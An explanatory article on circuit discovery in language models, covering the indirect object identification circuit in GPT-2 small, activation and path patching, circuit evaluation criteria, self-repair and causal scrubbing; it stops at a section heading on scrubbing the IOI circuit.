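# Circuit discovery in language models: the indirect object identification circuit, path patching, causal scrubbing and ACDC

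## What is a circuit in a language model, and how is one found?

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one of the network's behaviours. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a trained network's internals to try to work out what algorithm it runs. The usual example in language models comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and attributed most of the model's success at it to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe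 the IOI circuit as the most studied circuit in a language model.

### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers, which passes through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately, so any information about "Mary" at the last word of the prompt must have arrived through attention heads.

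Neither kind of component overwrites the vector it works on. Each adds its output to it, so the vector at a given position is a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier components have written there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. One layer's update is

x(i+1) = x(i) + h(i,0) + … + h(i,11) + m(i)

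where x(i) is the stream on entry to layer i, h(i,j) is the output of head j in that layer and m(i) is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the sum, a step known as layer normalisation, and converts it into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Because components add their outputs to a running sum, whatever a head in layer 3 writes is still part of that sum when layer 9 reads it, unless a component in between has written its negative. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero) can therefore draw directly on every component in layers 0 to 8, not just those in layer 8. Elhage and colleagues describe these connections with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix through which one layer writes and the matrix through which a later layer reads. This product gives the strength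 of the connection between the two layers, however many layers lie between them.

The model is a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one. An attention head has three inputs, called the query, key and value. The query and key together determine which earlier positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Researchers often count the edges into each input separately. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

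### Circuits as subgraphs

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had earlier used the word in a somewhat different sense in *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Their nodes were features. A feature is a direction in the space of a layer's neuron activations that has a meaning, such as "a curve in this orientation". Their edges were the weights between features, and they could read some of the algorithm off those weights. For example, the strong positive weights from early curve detectors into a later one trace out a curve.

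Nodes in Wang and colleagues' sense, unlike those in the 2020 sense, don't come with an interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. Because an attention head exists whether or not anybody understands it, circuits of heads are easy to specify and search for. But including a head in a circuit doesn't explain what it does there, and it may do more than one thing. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) found evidence that a single head in a small two-layer transformer both continued repeated sequences and, separately, made any token that had already appeared more likely to appear again. Nodes can also be finer than heads. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) mention individual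 neurons and the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable directions.

However, a subgraph cannot run by itself, because its components take in a sum to which the whole model normally contributes. Anyone who proposes a circuit therefore has to decide what should replace the excluded components' outputs and how to score the result.

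### Scoring the output

The usual score for the IOI task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit difference of 3.0 makes "Mary" about twenty times as likely as "John", since e³ ≈ 20. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this score because, apart from the final normalisation, it is a linear function of the residual stream, so the contributions of the components add up. Contributions to a probability don't add up this way, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the word's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Taking a difference also cancels out the effect of any component that promotes names in general without favouring the right one.

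The score has blind spots. An intervention that simply damages the model can raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong name's logit. And some heads push against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can look better than the model it is supposed to explain. KL divergence deals with the second problem by comparing entire distributions. If P is the model's distribution over next tokens and Q the circuit's, then

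KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

summed over every token w. It equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, and it penalises a departure in either direction. The price is that it also registers changes that have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John.

### What to put in place of a removed component

Researchers remove a component's information by replacing its output with something else, which is called ablation. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may have come to depend on a head's average output as a constant background, and deleting it disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

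Wang and colleagues used mean ablation instead, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of prompts. The average keeps what is constant across those prompts and removes what varies, so what the ablation deletes depends on the choice of prompts. Suppose a head signals that some name has occurred twice. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over IOI prompts would preserve the signal. They therefore averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They also averaged within each sentence template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a noun in another, and they wanted to preserve that grammatical information. Mean ablation is still in use. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applies it to heads in models of three to four billion parameters.

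An average can still be a vector that the head never produces. For example, if a head writes in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the rest, its mean output is close to zero. Resampling ablation avoids this by replacing a component's output with its output on another prompt, which keeps the activations closer to those that normally occur in the model. Like averaging, it preserves whatever the prompts have in common.

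The choice of replacement activations can change how important a head appears. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that N-", where N is a number. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they replaced the activations of head 5.6 with those from a noise-corrupted version of the number, but was 88.0% when they used activations from a prompt with a different number. They speculate, plausibly, that the head helps register that the token is a number. If so, the head counts as part of the mechanism only if the behaviour under study includes recognising a number. Researchers decide whether it does when they choose the replacement activations, before they run the test.

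### Activation patching

Resampling a component and measuring how the answer changes is also the basic way to look for a circuit. This method, called activation patching, uses two prompts that differ in the property being studied. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the other prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value and let everything downstream recompute. The change in the logit difference is that component's effect.

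Copying a component's activation from the altered prompt into the original tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still wrong. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A alone doesn't change the output, because B still works. Patching one component at a time in only one direction will therefore miss components in one of these two cases.

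A second limitation led Wang and colleagues to a new method. After a patch, every later component receives the altered stream, so a head that writes the answer itself can produce the same results as one that affects the answer only through a later head.

### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell these cases apart. It requires an original input, an altered input, a sender (one attention head) and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. In their IOI experiments, the altered input was the same sentence with three random names. The procedure takes four runs of the model.

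1. Run the model on the altered input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original input and store those as well.
3. Run it on the original input again, giving the sender its output from the altered input and holding every other attention head at its original output. MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. Record the value that each receiver would now have.
4. Run it on the original input a last time, with the sender back to normal and the receivers set to the recorded values. Everything after the receivers recomputes. Measure the logit difference.

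Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through an intermediate head. Routes through MLPs stay open, so a "direct" effect here is one that doesn't pass through another attention head. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of inputs. They began at the logits and worked backwards, using the heads found at one step as the receivers for the next.

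A made-up example shows how path patching differs from activation patching. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0. Head A adds 2.0 directly, and its output also causes a later head B to add 1.0. The remaining 1.0 comes from elsewhere. On the altered input, A contributes nothing, either directly or through B. Activation patching of A therefore lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, an effect of 3.0. Path patching from A to the logits keeps B's output at its original value, so the logit difference falls only to 2.0, an effect of 2.0. Path patching from A to B removes B's contribution but keeps A's direct one, so the logit difference falls to 3.0, an effect of 1.0.

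If B instead responds to A by writing −2.0, the two effects cancel and activation patching gives zero for A. A search that relied on it would miss A, even though this head has a large direct effect. In real models the effects seldom add up this cleanly, because attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method from a sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. A hypothesis in their framework divides all paths into important and unimportant ones. To test it, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layer functions, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

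G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path. To test the hypothesis that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, one can change only the x that feeds f₀ inside f₁(f₀(x) + x), leave the other three alone, and check whether the result changes. This test was applied to a standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. On a scale where 0% means no better than treating those heads as irrelevant and 100% means matching the model's loss on every example, the simple account scored 28.2%. Adding more paths to the account raised the score to 73.5%.

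The sender-and-receiver version of path patching remains common. *APP* (2025) lists path patching among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits, but notes that circuit discovery still requires a lot of computation. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies path patching to pairs of heads involved in reasoning.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

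Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for showing that a set of heads makes up the mechanism, because finding heads with large effects is not enough. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit, run with everything outside it mean-ablated. Let F(C) be the circuit's average logit difference over IOI prompts, and let C∖K be the circuit with the set of components K also knocked out.

For a circuit C to be faithful to the model M, |F(M) − F(C)| must be small. For the IOI circuit this difference was 0.46, and F(M) was 3.56. But F is an average over prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that scored 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half would appear perfectly faithful despite being wrong on every prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues raise this objection and recommend measures that compare the outputs prompt by prompt, such as average KL divergence.

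A circuit can match the model on every prompt and still omit half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical, separate subcircuits, C₁ and C₂, joined by an OR, so that either can produce the answer alone. With invented numbers, suppose F is 3 when at least one subcircuit works and 0 when neither does. Someone who has found only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = F(M) = 3 and conclude that C₁ is a perfectly faithful account of the model.

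The completeness criterion exposes the omission. It requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model must still match when the same parts are removed from both. If K is all of C₁, the circuit is empty and scores 0, but the model still has C₂ and scores 3, which is the largest possible gap. This kind of redundancy occurs in real models. GPT-2 small, for example, contains backup heads that take over when the main ones are knocked out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the components need not be exact duplicates. If many components decide an answer by majority vote, any majority of them will look sufficient. Completeness is hard to check in practice because the number of subsets grows so quickly. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them.

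Minimality guards against padding. For each component v in the circuit there should be some set K, drawn from the rest of the circuit, for which

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. The freedom to choose K is there because of redundancy. In the OR model, removing one component of C₁ from the full circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ changes nothing, since C₂ covers for it. Knock out C₂ first and the same removal takes the score from 3 to 0, so the component has earned its place.

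Later papers use some of these terms for different formulas, so their scores are not always comparable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as a ratio. It subtracts the score with everything ablated from both the circuit's score and the model's score, then divides the first result by the second, so 1 is ideal. For completeness, ablating the circuit should bring the model's score down to the fully ablated level. This amounts to Wang and colleagues' criterion with K fixed as the entire circuit. It would detect the missing C₂ in the OR example with a single measurement, but it does not test whether the circuit and model still agree when only part of the circuit is ablated.

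## How does GPT-2 small choose the right name?

Wang and colleagues built their test sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names. Each sentence introduces two people and then has one give or say something to the other. The order of the names in the opening varies, so the model can't succeed by always picking the first name or always the second. Over 100,000 sentences, the mean logit difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues call the altered inputs, which have three unrelated names, "ABC" sentences, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to".

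In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they call "Mary" the indirect object (IO) and the two mentions of "John" S1 and S2, for subject. END is the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names: Mary, John, John.
2. Drop any name that occurs twice: John.
3. Output the name that remains: Mary.

Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes.

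| Class | Heads | Number | Active at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2 | the word after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 3 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 4 | S2 | the word after S1 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 4 | END | S2 |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 3 | END | IO |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | 2 | END | IO |
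| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | 8 | END | varies |

### Tracing the answer back from the output

Wang and colleagues started at the logits, using path patching to measure the direct effect of every head at END. Altering head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, these heads place 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues call them Name Movers because they seem to copy whatever name they attend to.

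To check this, "Interpretability in the Wild" calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. The calculation took the residual stream at the name after the first MLP, passed it through the head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for all three Name Movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence because it shows what the heads do with names in general, not just their effect on one set of prompts.

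A head that copies any name must still attend to the right one. Wang and colleagues therefore used path patching to find what influences the Name Movers' queries, which determine where these heads attend from END. They identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they altered the input from these four heads to the queries, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads are called S-Inhibition heads because they normally suppress attention to the subject.

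S-Inhibition heads could do this by passing on the name to avoid ("John") or the place to avoid (where "John" first stood). Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. They separated the two by patching in the heads' outputs from modified sentences. "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" has the same position signal as the original but an unrelated token signal. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same token signal, but its position signal now points to where "Mary" stands in the original. Combining such changes gave six conditions, with these logit differences:

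| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The results fit a simple sum fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, while t is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The position signal has more than twice the effect of the token signal. With both signals inverted, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary". Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, so the position signal probably encodes the distance from S2 back to S1 rather than S1's absolute position in the text.

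The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so other heads must already have brought the position of the first "John" there. Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values found four such heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0, called Duplicate Token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word that followed the first. They depend on the Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information about "John" onto "went" so that the induction heads can find it. The remaining Duplicate Token and induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) act through the S-Inhibition heads' keys and have less distinct attention patterns.

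Wang and colleagues also tested these early heads outside the task, on a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy, while head 0.10 did not stand out.

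Replacing the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads with ones that carried an altered position signal reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads supply the position signal but little of the token signal. How they write the position is less clear, and the authors say they skipped checks of the weights for lack of time.

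### Heads that push against the right answer

Altering heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, which means that they normally reduce the model's preference for "Mary". These Negative Name Movers attend to names just as Name Movers do, but lower the logit of whatever they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

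*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found that its role isn't specific to this task. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. Deleting everything the head does except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. In an IOI sentence, the Name Movers in layer 9 have already predicted "Mary", a word from earlier in the text, so 10.7 suppresses it even though it is correct.

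They suggest, among other things, that such heads form to curb crude copying that the model learned earlier. Saved training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models, are consistent with that order. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that a Pythia model with 160 million parameters chose the right name only 31.7% of the time at step 2,000, well below chance, even as it kept getting better at predicting ordinary text. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, while the head that would later suppress it gave it less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting that head's final weights into the early checkpoint recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual gain in logit difference, depending on model size.

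### Heads that compensate for missing ones

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found other heads writing the answer. They classed eight of these as Backup Name Movers because each had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. The threshold was arbitrary, and the eight heads behave differently from one another. Before the knockout, four already behave much like Name Movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

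In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used their own prompts to measure how the backup heads take over from the Name Movers. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows directly that the backup heads' response matters.

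Wang and colleagues guessed that this redundancy came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But dropout can't be necessary, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout and saw later attention layers compensate in the same way. This compensation is now usually called self-repair.

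Self-repair after the Name Movers are removed appears to have several causes. Part of it occurs because the negative heads have less to suppress when the Name Movers are no longer predicting "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of self-repair on IOI sentences to the two negative heads. Backup heads contribute differently, by attending more to a name when the Name Movers stop copying it.

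Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, add a cause of self-repair that involves no other head. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up what remains. Across several model families on ordinary text, they found that self-repair was partial and varied widely from one token to the next, and that normalisation accounted for perhaps 30% of it. Normalisation seems to matter less for the IOI backup heads. When Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew by about 80% as much as before.

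Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the backup heads, despite their name, are already active before other heads fail. They shifted the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards their values on the same sentence with the names exchanged. A dormant head should do nothing at first and then respond suddenly, but seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 responded roughly in proportion to the shift, always in the opposing direction. Head 10.7 responded seven times as strongly as any other. This fits the contribution of 0.57 that the backup heads made before Gong and colleagues removed anything. But ten heads on one task is a small sample, and two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, responded measurably under only one of the two ways of setting up the comparison.

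Self-repair also makes circuits harder to find. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that patching a head in the original sentence measures the head's own effect plus an interaction term that depends on the rest of the model. For backup heads the interaction is negative because the Name Movers already do the same job, so the backup heads look unimportant. Restoring heads one at a time in the altered sentence removes the interaction term, but then the Duplicate Token and Previous Token heads score near zero, since their output is useless unless other heads are working too.

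Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each head's effect with and without the Name Movers, then ranking heads by how much their effect grows when the Name Movers are removed. With this method, a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best alternative that uses only the intact model. However, the method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

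### How the circuit scored

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head. They then tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model. The two logit differences stayed close when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a greedy search for sets of heads that made them diverge found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. The sets it found mix heads from different classes (one consists of heads 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

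Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found further evidence that heads outside the circuit affect the choice of name. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit's 26 heads alone did. So when the circuit is ablated, the other 118 heads must, on balance, raise the wrong name's logit relative to the right one's.

Every head passed the minimality test, which requires that removing the head change the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total in some setting. With the other two Duplicate Token heads already removed, removing head 0.1 changed the logit difference by 1.30. Removing head 9.0 or 11.9 changed it by only 0.04, even with the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers already removed. I would give little weight to a pass at that level, because the experimenter can choose the most favourable setting for each head.

 

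As a baseline, Wang and colleagues also built a naive circuit of 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, with no backup or negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the naive circuit. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the naive circuit, the model kept far more of its performance. When a greedy search chose which heads to remove, the naive and full circuits did about equally badly.

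### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence in the middle of the prompt that names the indirect object a second time, such as "Mary had a good day". The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted this weakness from the circuit, although they concede that somebody could have found such sentences without it.

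The three-step algorithm predicts something worse than a 23.4% error rate, however. Dropping every repeated name leaves no name to output, yet the model was still right about three times in four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on similar sentences of their own, with these logit differences:

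| Sentences | Whole model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit outperforms the full model because the test includes each head only at certain positions. The Duplicate Token heads are included only at the second "John", and mean ablation removes their output at the second "Mary". Later heads can then act only on the repetition of "John", which guarantees the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking. In the full model, S-Inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", while in the circuit it attends mainly to "John".

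They then repeated the path patching search on the new sentences and found only the same 26 heads. The circuit lacked ten edges carrying information from the second "Mary" and another ten carrying information from the third. Adding them lowered the circuit's logit difference to a little under 80% of the model's. These results give some support to the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to the heads, but they count against the three-step algorithm as a description of what the heads compute together. It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. Order plays a part. Head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is "Mary".

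### What the circuit leaves unexplained

The largest gap in the circuit is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all twelve running in every test of the circuit, so the 87% figure is for the 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Knocking out the first MLP alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. Knocking out any other single MLP has little effect, but knocking out all eleven after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1. These eleven are therefore necessary as a group, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

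Wang and colleagues don't explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how induction heads come to supply a position instead of a prediction of the next word. They also looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, and again found a small set of heads that directly affect the logits, but not all of those heads attend to the two names.

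## Does the IOI circuit survive stricter tests?

Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, but that test checks only which heads belong in the circuit. With the same 26 heads, the result would be the same even if the S-Inhibition heads did something quite different from what Wang and colleagues believe. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a stricter test that covers both which parts matter and what each part computes. It was partly inspired by the IOI work.

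### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- a graph G of the model's computation, in which researchers may split or merge nodes as long as the outputs stay the same;
- a smaller graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?";
- a mapping from each node of I to a different node of G, which also has to preserve the edges of I.

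Anything in G without a counterpart in I is irrelevant to the behaviour, according to the hypothesis.

This permits two kinds of swap. If a node of I has the same value on two inputs, researchers can replace the matching activation in the model with its value on the other input. They can also replace any irrelevant activation with its value on any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform just as well after all these swaps at once.

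Redwood Research's example is a model that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D computes whether either check succeeded. Component C and the third number don't matter. Consider the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both have a first number above 3, so A's activation on one can replace its activation on the other. D's activations are also interchangeable, because at least one check succeeds on each input. B's are not, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not.

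The algorithm works backwards from the output. For the input (5, 6, 7), one run might go as follows (the inputs other than the original two are invented):

1. For D, draw a random input on which the "either" check has the same result, say (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, draw an input that matches (8, 0, 4) in having a first number above 3, say (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one that matches it in having a second number of 3 or less, say (9, 2, 5). For C, draw any input.
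3. Compute A with 4 as the first number and B with 2 as the second, taking the other numbers from further random inputs.
4. Compute D from these activations, and score the output against the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

B's activation now corresponds to "no", although 6 is above 3. The hypothesis allows this because only the result of the "either" check is supposed to affect the output. Researchers repeat the procedure for many inputs and report how much of the model's performance survives:

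loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Here L is the loss, which is lower for better predictions. For the bracket classifier described below, L_random is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

### Why the swaps use real activations

Redwood Research argues for resampling on the grounds that people who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no task-relevant information about the current input. Resampling tests this claim directly, because it breaks only the connection between the output and the current input. People rarely mean that the model makes no use of the output at all. Testing that stronger claim could involve replacing the output with enormous numbers, which would ruin almost any model's performance.

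Replacing a module's output with zeros or an average can give misleading results. Suppose a model normally relies on modules M1 and M2, but dropout during training has led it to use M3 whenever M2's output is zero. Zeroing M2 brings in M3, so performance hardly changes and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a normal-looking output that is wrong for the input, so M3 doesn't take over and performance falls, showing that the model relies on M2.

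### Results on brackets and induction heads

Redwood Research first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Its researchers already had an explanation of this model:

- Claim 1: heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while head 2.1 checks that no closing bracket lacks a partner.
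- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first bracket's position, where head 0.0 has recorded the proportion of opening brackets.
- Claim 3: head 2.1 reads a separate check at each position in the string.

Claim 1 alone recovered 93% of the loss. Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88%, claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%, and all three recovered 72%. We should expect some decline, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps. The full version combines activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. So 93% for a vague explanation isn't necessarily better than 72% for a detailed one.

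But even at 72%, the scrubbed model does worse than a constant guess. Its loss is 1.22, compared with 0.0003 for the intact model and 4.30 after shuffling the answers. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so giving every string a 26% chance of being balanced would result in a loss of 0.573.

The authors conceded that they should have reported the comparison, but still considered the explanation meaningful. The model remains very confident after the swaps, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. They expected that rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures give their view some support, since the scrubbed model classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with about 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

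The second application tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model with no MLPs. Replacing the induction heads' outputs with ones from other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* measures each explanation by how much of this 0.053 gap it closes. In the standard account, the heads' queries and values depend only on the current token, and their keys depend only on a head that copies the previous token. When tested separately, these claims closed 51% of the gap for the queries, 90% for the values and 79% for the keys, but they closed only 35% when tested together.

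The researchers then changed the account in steps:

| Change to the account | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run with no swaps | 91% |
| Three of those heads count only as if they attended to the current token | 86% |

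The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91%, because leaving four heads alone explains nothing about them. The method proved useful for research, since its scores helped them find where an account that many people had accepted was substantially incomplete.

### Wrong explanations that pass

A high score does not guarantee a correct explanation. For the bracket classifier, the researchers' first version of claim 1 omitted the check for an opening bracket at the start and still recovered 88%. Strings that pass the equal-count check usually start with an opening bracket, so swaps based on the equal-count check alone mostly preserved the correct feature too. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

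Errors can also cancel, as they can in an average logit difference. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes a program that should add up a list of numbers but always returns a total that is 2 too high. The last number is always 1 or −1, and the hypothesis being tested is that it has no effect, which is false. Swapping it at random leaves the error at 2 half the time, lowers it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Ignoring components like the Negative Name Movers can also inflate a score.

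Vague hypotheses are another problem. If a single node of I stands for "sorts the list", the test can't show which sorting algorithm the model uses. Breaking the algorithm into its steps could let the test reject the wrong one. Redwood Research suggested having an adversary look for the added detail that changes the score most, so that an explanation would have to include every mechanism that matters.

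Causal scrubbing also makes only swaps that should leave performance unchanged. Causal abstraction lets researchers make swaps that should change the answer and check that it changes as expected, which would catch some wrong explanations that scrubbing misses. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents this approach as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. One objection is that swaps meant to change the answer may put the model in a state that never normally occurs, in which case a correct explanation could fail the test.

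Causal scrubbing can take a lot of compute, because the number of paths through a model can grow exponentially with its depth. Miller and colleagues left path-by-path tests out of their experiments for this reason.

### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

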